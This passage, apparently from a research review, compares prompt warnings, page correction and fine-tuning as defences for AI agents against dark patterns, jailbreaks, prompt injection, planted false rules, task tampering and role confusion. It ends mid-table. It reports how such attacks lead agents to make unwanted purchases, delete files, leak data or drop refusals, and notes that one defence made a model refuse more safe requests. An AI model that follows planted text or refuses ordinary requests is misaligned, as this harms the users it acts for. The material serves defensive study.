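On average, the list reduced the success rate of dark patterns by 12 percentage points (16% in relative terms), and the single description reduced it by 28.6 points (38%). Agents completed 23.4% of their tasks with no defence, 42.6% with the list and 58.3% with the single description, so the defences didn't work just by making agents give up. Even with the single description, agents fell for 46% of the dark patterns, while people who had received no warning fell for 31%.

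The second defence worked better although it described far fewer tricks. It told the agent that a trick was present and which kind it was, so the agent no longer had to work out whether anything on a long list applied. This suggests that these models had less trouble knowing about dark patterns than applying that knowledge to a particular page. The advice was also more definite than in the list, which may account for some of the difference.

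The study's main text describes the second defence as a separate model that finds the offending element on the page. In the test, however, the researchers assumed a perfect detector and supplied the text for the correct category themselves, and that text doesn't point to any element. The real detectors they tested correctly identified a dark pattern at some stage in 63% to 73% of tasks. If the second defence helped only in those tasks, its average benefit would be about 19 points. That would still be more than the list's benefit, but this estimate excludes any harm from false alarms on pages without dark patterns.

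Both defences helped most against urgency and social proof. With the single description, urgency patterns succeeded less than a fifth as often as with no defence, and social proof less than half as often. Both defences helped much less against obstruction, which had succeeded 95% to 100% of the time without a defence, and against other patterns that take several steps to get around. They also helped little against misdirection, where agents did worse with the single description than with the list.

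The advice in the warnings may explain part of this pattern. For urgency, the advice was to choose another product, which takes a single decision. For most forms of misdirection, it was to avoid being misled and focus on the task, and an agent that could do that wouldn't need the warning. Sneaking fits this explanation less well, because the advice was concrete (remove the item from the cart) and the improvement was still smaller. But removing an item takes more steps than choosing a different product.

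### Recognising the trick and choosing it anyway

Some agents identified the trick and still made the wrong choice. One website asked an agent whether it opposed not allowing the site to share its personal information. The agent called the question "a double negative, which is a deceptive pattern", and worked out that opposing "not allowing" means allowing. It decided that it didn't want to allow sharing, but then chose "yes", which allowed it.

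Another agent had been warned about the type of trick on the page. It described a pop-up as "a classic pressured sales tactic" and then decided to add the product to its cart because the deal might save money. A fuller description of the trick would probably have helped neither agent. Errors of this kind were the most common ones the researchers found in the reasoning of agents that failed despite a defence.

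Larger models were often easier to fool in *DECEPTICON*. Since larger models generally know more, this also suggests that missing knowledge isn't the main problem. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model family, dark patterns succeeded roughly 40% of the time against the smallest and 73.7% against the largest. Longer reasoning had a similar effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the success rate was about 38% with a limit of 256 reasoning tokens and 71.2% with a limit of 16,384. For OpenAI's o3, the rate stayed between 67% and 70% at every level of reasoning effort.

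Greater competence probably explains part of the increase. In TrickyArena, weaker agents often got stuck before a dark pattern could work on them, and the smallest Qwen model completed 11.7% of its tasks, compared with 38.6% for the largest. But competence doesn't explain all of Gemini's results. When its token limit rose from 2,048 to 16,384, it completed fewer tasks (26.9%, down from 38.5%), and dark patterns succeeded more often (71.2%, up from 57.7%).

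One task suggests how longer reasoning can hurt. Gemini had to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up claimed that one model would soon be gone forever. With the short limit, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different air fryer. With the long limit, it also closed the pop-up, but later treated it as a possible sign that the product was good and bought the advertised one. Gemini initially recognised the pop-up as promotional both times, so a warning at the start that only named urgency might not have changed the outcome.

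### Rules that a model doesn't apply

More capable models are not always easier to fool. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) tested five models with WebDecept, a tool that adds tricks to a simulated online shop. When a promotional pop-up appeared, GPT-4o clicked it in 53% of runs, while the newer GPT-5.1 never did.

Both models had received only a one-line caution that websites may not be trustworthy. The researchers also tested detailed rules that told agents to distrust pop-ups and banners, avoid clicking links that might lead off the site, and check the cart's contents and total price before paying. Every condition included a warning, so the experiment measures what detail added to a general caution, not whether the caution itself helped.

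The table shows the range across the five models, counting only runs in which the agent encountered the trick.

| Trick | Unsafe action with one-line caution | Unsafe action with detailed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Unrequested donation in the cart | 100% | 11–27% |
| Total price raised by 20% | 100% | 75–100% |
| Link leading to another page or site | 100% | 84–100% |
| Promotional pop-up | 0–100% | 0–41% |

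The rules worked well against the donation and poorly against the higher price, although they required agents to check for both. An agent can see an unrequested item by reading the cart, but to catch a wrong total it has to add up the prices. With the rules, GPT-5.1 never caught the 20% increase, but it did better when the researchers raised the total to 1.5 or 2 times the correct amount. Changing how the agent saw the page didn't help it catch the 20% increase. The model had all the information it needed, and the rule specified the check, so a more detailed rule would probably not have solved the problem.

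In the donation tasks, the rules mainly led GPT-5.1 to make no purchase instead of one with an unwanted donation. Its completion rate fell from 53% to 9%, but WebDecept counts a purchase as complete even if it includes the donation, and with the one-line caution, every agent that reached the donation went on to checkout with it. GPT-4o did better with the same rules. It completed 46% of these tasks, mostly without the donation, which shows that an agent could avoid the trick and still complete the purchase.

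### Naming the type and pointing to the instance

A warning can name a type of attack, such as "Shops may add unrequested items to the cart", or point to a specific instance, such as "The second item in this cart is a donation that the user didn't request". A developer can write the first kind in advance, but someone or something has to inspect the page to write the second. The better defence in *DECEPTICON* falls between the two because it named the type of attack used on the page but didn't point to the offending element.

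*Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) compared a fixed warning about deceptive design with one based on the current page. To produce the second warning, a model assessed the page and passed its warning to the agent. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, a much newer model than those in *DECEPTICON*. The table shows how often at least one trick succeeded.

| Test | No defence | Fixed warning | Warning about the current page |
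|---|---|---|---|
| TrickyArena, one dark pattern (88 cases) | 29.5% | 17.0% | 27.3% |
| TrickyArena, two to four dark patterns (68 cases) | 54.4% | 50.0% | 47.1% |
| WebDecept (315 cases) | 37.5% | 26.7% | 12.4% |

In TrickyArena's cases with one dark pattern, the fixed warning did better than a warning about the current page, and the agent completed 71 of the 88 tasks under all three conditions. More than half of the fixed warning's net advantage came from a privacy notice on the health website. The agent accepted the notice's invasive terms in all six cases with no defence, in all six with a warning about the page, and in one with the fixed warning. A warning about the current page can't help if the model assessing the page misses the trick or the agent disregards the warning. But in three cases involving a data-sharing setting, the agent avoided the trick every time without a defence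 and fell for it every time with the fixed warning.

On WebDecept, the order reversed, and the warning about the page protected better than the fixed one, mainly because of the altered price. The agent went ahead despite the higher total in 39 of 45 cases with no defence, 35 with the fixed warning, and one with the warning about the page. Assessing the page separately seems to have prompted a check that agents often skip while shopping. The warning about the page also helped with redirected links, which tricked the agent 22 times, compared with 36 under the fixed warning.

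In both of those scenarios, WebDecept specifies no safe way to complete the purchase, which rewards an agent for stopping. In the other 225 cases, the two warnings worked about equally well. Tricks succeeded 5.8% of the time with the fixed warning and 7.1% with the warning about the page, compared with 17.8% without a defence. Pointing to the instance may therefore help most when spotting the trick takes work that the agent won't do on its own. Naming the type may be enough when an item plainly doesn't belong in the cart. Every case contained a trick, so these figures don't show how either warning would affect shopping on honest websites.

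A developer can go further and check each click before the agent makes it. In *Don't Click That*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026) built a checker that receives a screenshot, the user's task and the position of a proposed click, and classifies the click as legitimate, useless or deceptive. The agent can carry out only clicks that the checker classifies as legitimate. In one configuration, this reduced failures caused by deception from 23.5% of tasks to 1.5% and raised task completion from 43.5% to 58.0%.

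The full checker combines training with written guidance drawn from its past mistakes, but Yang and colleagues tested only the stage that uses written guidance. In TrickyArena's cases with one dark pattern, tricks succeeded 34.1% of the time with this stage and 29.5% without it. The difference is four cases and may be due to chance, but there is no sign that judging individual clicks helped.

Yang and colleagues favour a different approach, Veer. When the agent proposes an action that would have an unwanted result, Veer corrects the page, for example by declining unnecessary consent, and then lets the agent continue. It cut the tricks' success rate to 4.5% in TrickyArena's cases with one dark pattern and to 0.3% on WebDecept. Veer ran on the same model as the agent, so its advantage didn't come from a more knowledgeable model.

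Correcting the page also worked much better than only blocking the agent's unwanted actions. When the researchers removed the corrections from Veer, task completion in the same TrickyArena cases fell from 86.4% to 51.1%. A warning that tells an agent only what to avoid may leave it with a similar problem, because the agent still has to find a safe way to finish the task.

### Testing the same warning on each model

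A warning that works on one model may do little for another. Given the same detailed rules in WebDecept, GPT-4o clicked personalised pop-ups in 6% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked them in 89%, so the warning's level of detail can't explain the difference.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) reports similar variation in tool calls. The study was published in August and corrected in October. Some of its agents manage files and have a false record in their memory telling them to delete those files. In one test with 100 trials per condition, a defence in the prompt reduced GPT-4.1-mini's deletion rate from 100% to 1%. Defences also reduced the rate to zero in GPT-5.1, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Leong concludes that prompt defences can work for particular models but that developers need to check them on each one.

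An earlier comparison in the same project tested specificity more directly. A defence matched to the attack's mechanism reportedly protected GPT-4.1-mini but barely helped GPT-5.1, while a generic defence did the reverse. Leong could not locate logs of the individual trials and does not rely on this result. The comparison therefore can't establish that some models are better protected by a generic warning than a specific one, but a developer could test both before choosing.

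## Does protection reach attacks the warning did not describe?

A developer can only warn a model about attacks that somebody already knows of, and attackers can respond by trying others. A warning is worth more if its protection transfers, meaning that it also covers cases the text doesn't describe. Transfer comes in four kinds, and a warning can succeed at one and fail at another:

- to another type of attack, such as from a planted command to a planted lie
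- to another channel, such as from the user's message to a web page or the result of a tool call
- to another model, when a developer reuses a warning that worked elsewhere
- to an attacker who responds to the defence by revising the attack

Researchers have mostly studied transfer to other types of attack. Many of the defences they used only restate the task or ask for good behaviour, without mentioning an attack. When one of these defences fails, a warning that names the attack might still have worked.

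| Defence | What it adds to the prompt | Describes an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reminder | Be responsible and avoid harmful content | No |
| Repeating the request | The user's task again, after the outside text | No |
| Marking outside text | Symbols where the outside text begins and ends | No |
| Ranking sources | Which sources to believe when they conflict | Partly: it also forbids following requests found in outside text |
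| Ban on embedded commands | Don't carry out commands in the text | Yes |
| Warning about malicious users | They may try to change the instructions | Yes |
| Auditing instructions | Inspect scripts and check that they fit the task | No |

### Familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks

The self-reminder, which Xie and colleagues had introduced to protect ChatGPT, showed an early sign of trouble. *All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) tested it on GPT-3.5 with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. Some of the jailbreaks were prompts that people had written and shared online, and two programs generated the rest. An attack counted as successful if any of about 25 attempts at a question got a direct answer.

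| Jailbreaks | No defence | Self-reminder | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 51.3% | 35.9% | 30% |
| Machine-written, existing program | 72.8% | 67.2% | 8% |
| Machine-written, Takemoto's program | 81.0% | 75.4% | 7% |

With the reminder in place, the hand-written jailbreaks worked about as often as asking the question repeatedly, but the machine-written ones worked almost as well as before. Takemoto suggests that the reminder helps the model recognise the distinctive, elaborate set-ups of hand-written jailbreaks, while machine-written ones read much like ordinary questions. If so, the reminder's protection depended on the model's existing idea of what a jailbreak looks like.

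The hand-written prompts may also have been easier to stop because OpenAI had probably been training against prompts like them. They came from a fixed collection, and their success rate on GPT-3.5 with no reminder had already dropped from 77.2% to 51.3% across three 2023 versions of the model. The programs wrote new prompts for each question and kept going until one worked, so novelty and persistence may explain part of the difference.

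General safety prompts have also done little against some newer jailbreaks. Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, told three models to refuse anything harmful or illegal, then tested them against four families of jailbreak. In Gemini 3 Flash, the attack success rate fell by 0.2 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on the family. The largest drop was in Llama 3.1 8B, where one family's success rate fell from 45.0% to 29.1%. Against two of the other families, the prompt lowered that model's rate by less than 1.5 points.

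### A new rule after each failure

Hu and Hooi's own defence is built on the assumption that a warning won't cover everything, so it writes a new one whenever an attack gets through. The system starts with an empty memory. For each request, a language model judges whether the form of the request matches an attack already in memory, and retrieves at most two rules that apply. In a second step, the system chooses whether to answer, refuse gently or refuse outright. It then checks whether the reply was harmful and, if so, adds a rule that describes the form of the attack but not its topic.

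Leaving out the topic is what lets a rule cover more than the case that produced it. In one example, the system wrote a rule about layered role-play after a request for help in breaking into software. The rule later stopped a request about firearms that used the same kind of role-play. Across the three models and four families, attack success with the memory was between 0.1% and 3.5%, and in Gemini it was close to zero after the first batch of 20 attacks. (A rate of 0.1% is less than one success in the 520 prompts of the test collection, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

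We don't know whether rules learned from one attack family help against another. Hu and Hooi ran each family separately and emptied the memory before each run, so their results can only show transfer between topics within a family. They also write that the system withstood an adaptive attack that combined several forms, but they give no figures. Even if rules never transfer between families, the memory could still be useful because it shortens the time a new attack keeps working. But the first attacks of a new kind get through, and the system learns from them only if it detects that its own reply was harmful.

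Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B still went along with the jailbreaks much more often when the prompt included the relevant rules only as reminders, without the step that decides whether to refuse. The models also often failed to refuse when the prompt contained every rule in memory instead of only the relevant ones. So an accurate description of the attack was not enough to protect these small models, and a long list of descriptions worked badly, much as the general list in *DECEPTICON* did worse than the one description that applied.

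The memory also made Qwen2.5-7B refuse more safe requests. On a set of safe requests that contain alarming words, such as asking how to kill a computer process, it refused 3.6% with an empty memory and 9.6% with rules from all four families. The paper's abstract states that refusals don't increase as the memory grows, which these figures contradict.

### Commands and false rules

With prompt injection, the same lack of transfer appears even when the warning does describe an attack. In *Reasoning Hijacking*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) asked models to make simple decisions, such as whether an email was spam. Some texts contained a direct command to ignore the instructions and give a particular answer, while others contained false rules for making the decision. For example, a spam email might state that only messages with links count as spam. A model that follows this rule still classifies the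 email as instructed, but it uses the attacker's definition of spam.

The researchers tried three defences. One warned that malicious users might try to change the instructions, another told the model not to carry out commands in the text, and the third only repeated the task. The table shows how often each attack reversed a decision that Gemma 3 27B had otherwise made correctly.

| Task and attack | No defence | Warning about malicious users | Ban on embedded commands | Task repeated |
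|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, command | 98.7% | 4.7% | 15.0% | 97.7% |
| Toxic comments, false rules | 93.7% | 94.2% | 95.7% | 94.2% |
| Film reviews, command | 94.9% | 1.8% | 45.2% | 93.7% |
| Film reviews, false rules | 93.9% | 94.4% | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| Spam, command | 100.0% | 21.8% | 80.0% | 90.4% |
| Spam, false rules | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% |

The warning worked far better than repeating the task against direct commands, which is good evidence that describing an attack to the model helps. It did nothing against false rules, except on the much smaller Qwen3-4B, where it lowered their success by 1 to 6 points. Even with the warning, false rules still reversed 77% to 87% of that model's decisions.

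The warning's protection varied even among command attacks. With the warning in place, a longer and more elaborate command reversed 99.9% of Gemma's decisions about toxic comments and 45.6% of its decisions about reviews.

None of the three defences told the model that a text might contain false rules. A warning that did might have helped, but a developer would have to think of the attack before writing one. Liu and colleagues also didn't report whether the defences, including the successful warning, changed the models' accuracy on texts with no attack.

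### Tampering with a task in progress

A false statement can do more harm when it misleads an agent than when it misleads a spam filter. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 90 cases in which planted text corrupts the agent's existing task rather than giving it a new one. In one, the user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which allows $899.99. The buyer's evidence includes a claim that the refund should be $1,074.99. Paying a refund fits the task, and only the amount is wrong.

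The user's request always specifies which source settles the question, so the agent can infer that the buyer doesn't decide the amount. The researchers then varied what the planted text misrepresents while keeping the harmful result the same. For example, the buyer could demand $1,074.99, cite a policy that doesn't exist, or claim that the platform has already authorised the higher amount. They ran the cases on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5. The table gives the average attack success rate. "Sources ranked" refers to a system prompt, written for each setting, that sets out which sources the agent should trust on which questions.

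| What the planted text misrepresents | No defence | Outside text marked | Request repeated | Sources ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 15.0% | 12.7% | 6.3% | 7.2% |
| The rule for deciding | 21.2% | 19.0% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| The consequences | 13.7% | 12.0% | 7.9% | 6.8% |
| The available options | 19.0% | 17.5% | 12.7% | 10.3% |
| The meaning of a record | 12.4% | 11.5% | 7.4% | 5.5% |
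| The current facts | 18.6% | 18.9% | 15.8% | 11.6% |

Marking outside text hardly helped, with an average benefit of 1.4 points over all the attacks. Repeating the user's request helped considerably more. It cut the success of attacks on the goal by 58%, but of attacks that misstated the facts by only 15%. This difference makes sense, because a reminder of the task directly counters a rival goal, but an agent reminded to settle a refund can still get the amount wrong.

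Ranking the sources worked best overall, with an average attack success rate of 8.9%, compared with 10.4% for repeating the request and 17.0% for no defence. In the marketplace setting, the prompt explained that platform records outrank what buyers and sellers write, because both sides have money at stake. This comes close to a warning that transfers to other attacks. It specifies which source to trust on which question, with very little about what an attack looks like, so it applies to false facts as much as to commands. A vaguer version that ranked only system settings, user instructions and tool results had a higher attack success rate of 12.8%.

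Zhang and colleagues caution that these prompts state the principle on which they built the cases, so the results may be too favourable. A developer also has to know the right ranking beforehand. On runs with no planted text, agents completed at least 98.5% of their tasks with any of the prompt defences, compared with 95.3% without one. But those runs don't show whether an agent with these defences would also wrongly dismiss a buyer's statement.

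### Following less and flagging less

In the same study, repeating the user's request after every tool result made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to follow the planted text, but also less likely to resist it openly. A language model read the records of many of the runs and classified how Claude and GLM-5 had reacted to the text. With no defence, Claude followed it in 12.0% of runs, openly resisted it in 44.3%, and showed no sign of engaging with it in 43.4%. When the request was repeated, Claude followed the text in only 5.4% of runs and showed no sign of engaging with it in 71.0%, so open resistance must have fallen below 24%. Claude also pointed out manipulation less often. GLM-5 changed in the same direction by smaller amounts.

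Zhang and colleagues don't establish a cause, but a plausible one is that the repeated request is the last thing the agent reads before its next step, so it carries on with the task without discussing the buyer's evidence. The records don't show whether the agent noticed the manipulation and ignored it or never noticed it. The agents' actions improved while they voiced suspicion less, which is the reverse of what sceptics of warnings would expect. A developer therefore shouldn't judge a defence by how often the agent reports an attack.

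Both models were most likely to flag manipulation when the planted text attacked the goal, and least likely when it misstated the facts or the meaning of a record. Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in a filter that works much like PromptArmor, by removing suspicious text. When protecting these two agents, the filter completely removed 78% to 85% of the attacks on the goal but only 26% to 34% of those that misstated the facts or the meaning of a record. A filter that is nearly perfect on planted commands, as PromptArmor was with GPT-4.1, might therefore let many false statements through.

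### Who seems to be speaking

One possible reason that protection depends so much on how an attack looks is the way models identify where text came from. A model receives everything as a single stream, in which special markers label each stretch with a role, such as the user's message, a tool result or the model's own reasoning. Roles carry different authority, so a user may give orders, but a tool result should only supply information.

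Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models rely on role labels less than developers assume. On their account, a model also infers who is speaking from the style of the text, and it usually follows the style when the two conflict. They call this role confusion. An instruction on a web page can take over an agent because it sounds like a user wrote it, even though it is labeled as a tool result.

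To measure this, the researchers took ordinary passages of web text and put each one inside all five role labels in turn. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to work out the label from the model's hidden state. The words were identical in every version, so the probe could only learn what the labels themselves do to the hidden state. For each piece of text t, the probe gives a probability for every role. For the user's role it is:

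userness(t) = P(user | hₜ)

where hₜ is the hidden state at that point. The researchers calculated the same measure for the model's own reasoning and the other roles.

The researchers applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning. When they removed all the labels, it scored 83%. When they labelled the entire conversation as the user's message, the same passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. The probe had learned from labels alone but responded to style, which suggests that the model represents labels and style in the same way.

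Role confusion also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data through ordinary injections, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probe measured the least confusion and 70% where it measured the most. In another test, the researchers gave six OpenAI models harmful requests accompanied by text that resembled the model's own reasoning. The models had refused nearly all such requests before, but these attacks succeeded about 60% of the time. Absurd arguments worked almost as well as plausible ones. Rewriting the text to make the same argument in a different style reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%. The rewriting may have changed more than style, but such a large drop makes it hard to believe that the models were weighing the argument.

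Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist an injection. It can recognise a familiar attack, which works only against attacks that resemble known ones, or it can perceive that the text comes from a source with no authority to give orders, which would work against any wording. If this account is right, we can infer that a warning that names an attack mostly helps the model recognise it, so the warning should protect mainly against attacks that resemble the one it names. Marking outside text is meant to help the model perceive the source, but the mark is another label, and the model gives labels too little weight. This is consistent with the small benefit that Zhang and colleagues found.

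Ye and colleagues also found that plain statements about who wrote a text can change how the model perceives the text's role. An attacker can exploit this, but a developer might also be able to use it by stating clearly that what follows comes from a stranger. The attacker's statement would then compete with the developer's.

Role confusion can't explain every failure to transfer. An agent can correctly identify the buyer as the author of the evidence in a dispute and still accept the buyer's claim about the refund. The attacks with false rules depend partly on role confusion, because some of their planted text resembled the model's own reasoning. When Liu and colleagues left that text out, the false rules alone reversed 46–58% of an undefended Gemma's decisions, down from 94–96%, so the imitation accounts for much of the effect but not all of it.

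### Other channels and other models

A direct test would give a model one warning and then move the same attack from one channel to another, but researchers have rarely done this. The available evidence is mixed. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, text that resembled the model's reasoning worked both in the user's message and in a web page that an agent had to summarise, even though the models' existing defences were strong in both channels. In the web page, it succeeded in 56% to 70% of attempts, whereas ordinary injections succeeded in at most 2% of attempts for all but one of the models.

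Liu and colleagues' results offer a small piece of evidence for transfer. Their warning referred to malicious users, but in the spam test the commands were inside emails, whose senders are not the model's users. The warning still reduced the direct command's success rate against Gemma from 100% to 21.8%, so its effect was not limited to the source it named. This may be because the warning also told the model to concentrate on the email itself.

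The direction of a warning's effect is more consistent across models than its size. The detailed ranking of sources made all five models in the task-tampering study safer, but it reduced attack success by 75% in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 26% in DeepSeek V3.1. The vaguer ranking reduced it by 52% and 11%, respectively. Claude had the largest relative reduction even though it was already the most resistant of the five, so the warning wasn't simply compensating for a model's weakness. In GLM-5, the next most resistant, the detailed ranking reduced attack success by only 42%. The effect varied similarly across Leong's tool-calling agents.

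Marking outside text could backfire for a particular combination of model and attack. In the runs the researchers examined closely, GLM-5 followed 7.1% of attacks on a record's meaning when it had no defence and 18.6% when outside text was marked. That difference amounts to only a few runs, though, and across all attacks of this kind the rate rose from 9.0% to 11.8%.

### Attackers who respond

In all of the failures so far, the attacker did not adjust to the warning. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences, marking outside text and repeating the request, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Neither defence describes an attack, so this doesn't prove that a named warning would fail as badly. But an attacker who knows or guesses what a warning covers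 can choose a different attack, and the false rules show how little protection may then remain.

More explicit instructions have not solved the problem on newer models. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) told agents to inspect scripts and check their relevance before running them. Attacks on GPT-5.5 still succeeded 91.7% to 93.2% of the time, compared with 92.9% to 96.9% without the instructions. These attacks were not adaptive, because the researchers had refined them on other models and didn't revise them to get around the instructions. The researchers also seem to have tested only attacks that had already worked on another model, so the rates don't describe attacks in general. The instructions helped more in MiniMax-M3, where the largest drop was from 95.2% to 82.7%.

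*AutoDojo* makes it easier to test a defence against attackers who adapt to it. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built it on AgentDojo and a newer set of agent tasks, and it generates new injections for each defended agent instead of reusing a fixed list. They tested ten defences on five models and found that fixed tests often make a defence look much better than it is. On an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a filter trained to spot injections stopped every fixed attack, but the new attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Of the five defences that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that agent, four let some of the new attacks through.

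The exception was Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy. But in the task-tampering study, Progent lowered attack success only from 17.0% to 15.4%, because its policy permitted refunds of any amount. The defence that held up best against attackers who adapt to the defence did little against another type of attack, so a developer with evidence of one kind of transfer can't assume the others.

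### How much is left to prevent

A warning can only prevent attacks that would otherwise succeed, and some models now follow few ordinary injections. In Ye and colleagues' agent test, all but one of the models followed a standard injection in 2% of attempts or fewer, so a warning could have lowered the rate for those models by at most two percentage points.

Attacks that don't look like attacks still succeed much more often than obvious ones. Without a defence, task tampering succeeded 11% to 23% of the time, depending on the model, and text that imitated the model's reasoning succeeded far more often. Most of the tested prompts also helped least against these attacks. A developer who tests a new warning on a standard set of injections may see almost no improvement because the model already resists them, and will learn nothing about the attacks that still work. Most of the models in these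 tests date from 2025 or the first half of 2026, and the newest ones may be more resistant.

How often attacks succeed also depends on how the user phrases the task. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks into three groups. In the first, the user states the action and all its details. In the second, the user states the action but leaves the agent to look up details such as an amount. In the third, the user tells the agent to do whatever a message or document requires. Attacks succeeded much more often in the third group than in the other two. An instruction not to follow commands in outside text is hard to apply there, because the user has asked the agent to follow them.

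## Does training on an attack work better than a warning in the prompt?

The rest of the prompt, including the attack, can weaken a warning's effect. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so some researchers argue that developers should train knowledge of manipulation into the weights instead of restating it in every session.

In two earlier comparisons, a warning looked more effective than fine-tuning in Anil and colleagues' tests of many-shot jailbreaks, but less effective in Kanaan and colleagues' tests of false notices. The result may depend on what the training examples teach.

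### Training on labelled falsehoods

In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case for training. They argue that language models learn the wording of false claims as well as their content. Typical patterns include vague phrases such as "some experts believe", invented studies, and questions that assume a falsehood. In their view, deleting false claims from the training data would leave these habits in place, so they propose "model immunisation", fine-tuning a model on false claims that are each labelled as false and paired with a correction.

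The proposal sets four requirements. False claims should make up 5% to 10% of the fine-tuning text, because too few would have no effect and too many might teach the model to produce misinformation. Each claim needs a label and a correction. Developers must store the claims apart from anything the model should learn as fact, and record where each one came from. The collection should cover many subjects, languages and styles of falsehood, so that the model learns patterns and doesn't just memorise claims.

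Raza and colleagues fine-tuned four open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters on a mix of 1,611 false claims about politics, health and science and 30,609 ordinary question-and-answer pairs. On average, the models then rejected 76.0% of 200 new false claims, up from 45.8% before the training. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and their scores on a test of general knowledge barely changed.

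Training on false claims about one subject also gave some protection in others. After training on health claims alone, a model rejected 84.2% of new false claims about health, 68.5% of those about science and 61.8% of those about politics. Before training, the four models had rejected between 41.5% and 51.0% of the mixed set. If the starting rates were similar in each subject, the gain in the untrained subjects was about half the gain in health.

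It's hard to tell how much of this is better judgement. The rejection test contained no true claims, and neither did the training examples that taught the models to reject claims. The truthful examples were questions about reading passages, which look quite different from the false claims. A model could therefore do well on the test by rejecting anything presented as a claim, although the improvement on TruthfulQA suggests this isn't the full explanation. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that immunised models might refuse legitimate questions, but they didn't measure how often. They also didn't compare the training with a warning.

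In a 2026 commentary in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Sander van der Linden, whose work on inoculating people came up earlier, and Yara Kyrychenko also called for models to be immunised. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* quotes the commentary and describes the study that prompted it. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, gave 20 models false medical claims. The models tended to accept claims written in confident clinical prose, such as a false recommendation in a discharge note. Adding most kinds of logical fallacy to the same claims made the models less likely to accept them. A warning about fallacies would therefore target claims that these models were already less likely to accept.

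Van der Linden and Kyrychenko recommend inoculation prompting rather than the labelling of falsehoods that Raza and colleagues propose. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt includes an instruction to produce the misinformation. The evidence for this method comes from a different line of research, described at the end of this section.

### A direct comparison on six models

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) make the broadest direct comparison of a warning with fine-tuning. They asked six models yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hate speech, then sent each model up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. After each message, they asked for only a yes or no, because a longer reply might object to the argument even when the model's answer had changed. A model counted as resisting if it didn't switch from the right answer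 to the wrong one within the four messages.

The team tried three ways to increase resistance. First, they had the models state their confidence with each answer, since people who express an attitude repeatedly may hold it more firmly. This backfired in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. Second, they added a warning to the system prompt that told the models to maintain correct answers when faced with persuasive arguments. Third, they fine-tuned each model on 400 cases in which it had given way, to teach it to identify the rhetorical tactic and keep its answer.

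| Model | No defence | Warning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |

The table shows how often each model resisted the attack. Fine-tuning worked better than the warning in three of the six models, and the warning worked better in the other three. Average resistance was 32% with no defence, 55% with the warning and 51% with fine-tuning. When the models also had to state their confidence, the warning worked better in four of the six.

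A one-sentence warning tripled Llama 3.3 70B's resistance to the attack, while training on 400 of its own failures had almost no effect. The training methods may partly explain this. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, but for the open-weight models they used a method that takes less compute and adjusts only a small set of added weights. A developer with far more examples and full access to the weights might get much better results.

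All the messages argued for a wrong answer, so a model that never changed its answer would have scored 100%. The experiment can't show whether either defence left the models able to accept a good argument.

### Learning what attacks look like

Developers have trained models against prompt injection with much larger sets of examples. Two such defences, StruQ and SecAlign, separate the user's instruction from outside data in the prompt and train the model to ignore instructions in the data. StruQ trains the model on correct responses, while SecAlign trains it to prefer a good response over a bad one to the same input.

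A model can learn to pass such training without learning what makes an instruction malicious. Suppose that half of the training examples are attacks, and that the word "override" appears in 90% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless examples. Then

P(attack | "override") = (0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 99%

In training, a model that rejects every text containing the word is almost always right. Suppose that only one text in a thousand is an attack once the model is in use. If the word appears as often in attacks and in harmless texts as it did in training, only about 8% of the texts that contain it are attacks.

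*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for shortcuts of this kind, using only harmless inputs and varying one superficial feature at a time.

The first feature was position, because injected instructions usually come late in a prompt. The researchers put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt, asked for both answers, and counted how often the response had no usable answer for each question. The table gives the results for MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

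| Model | First question unanswered | Second question unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
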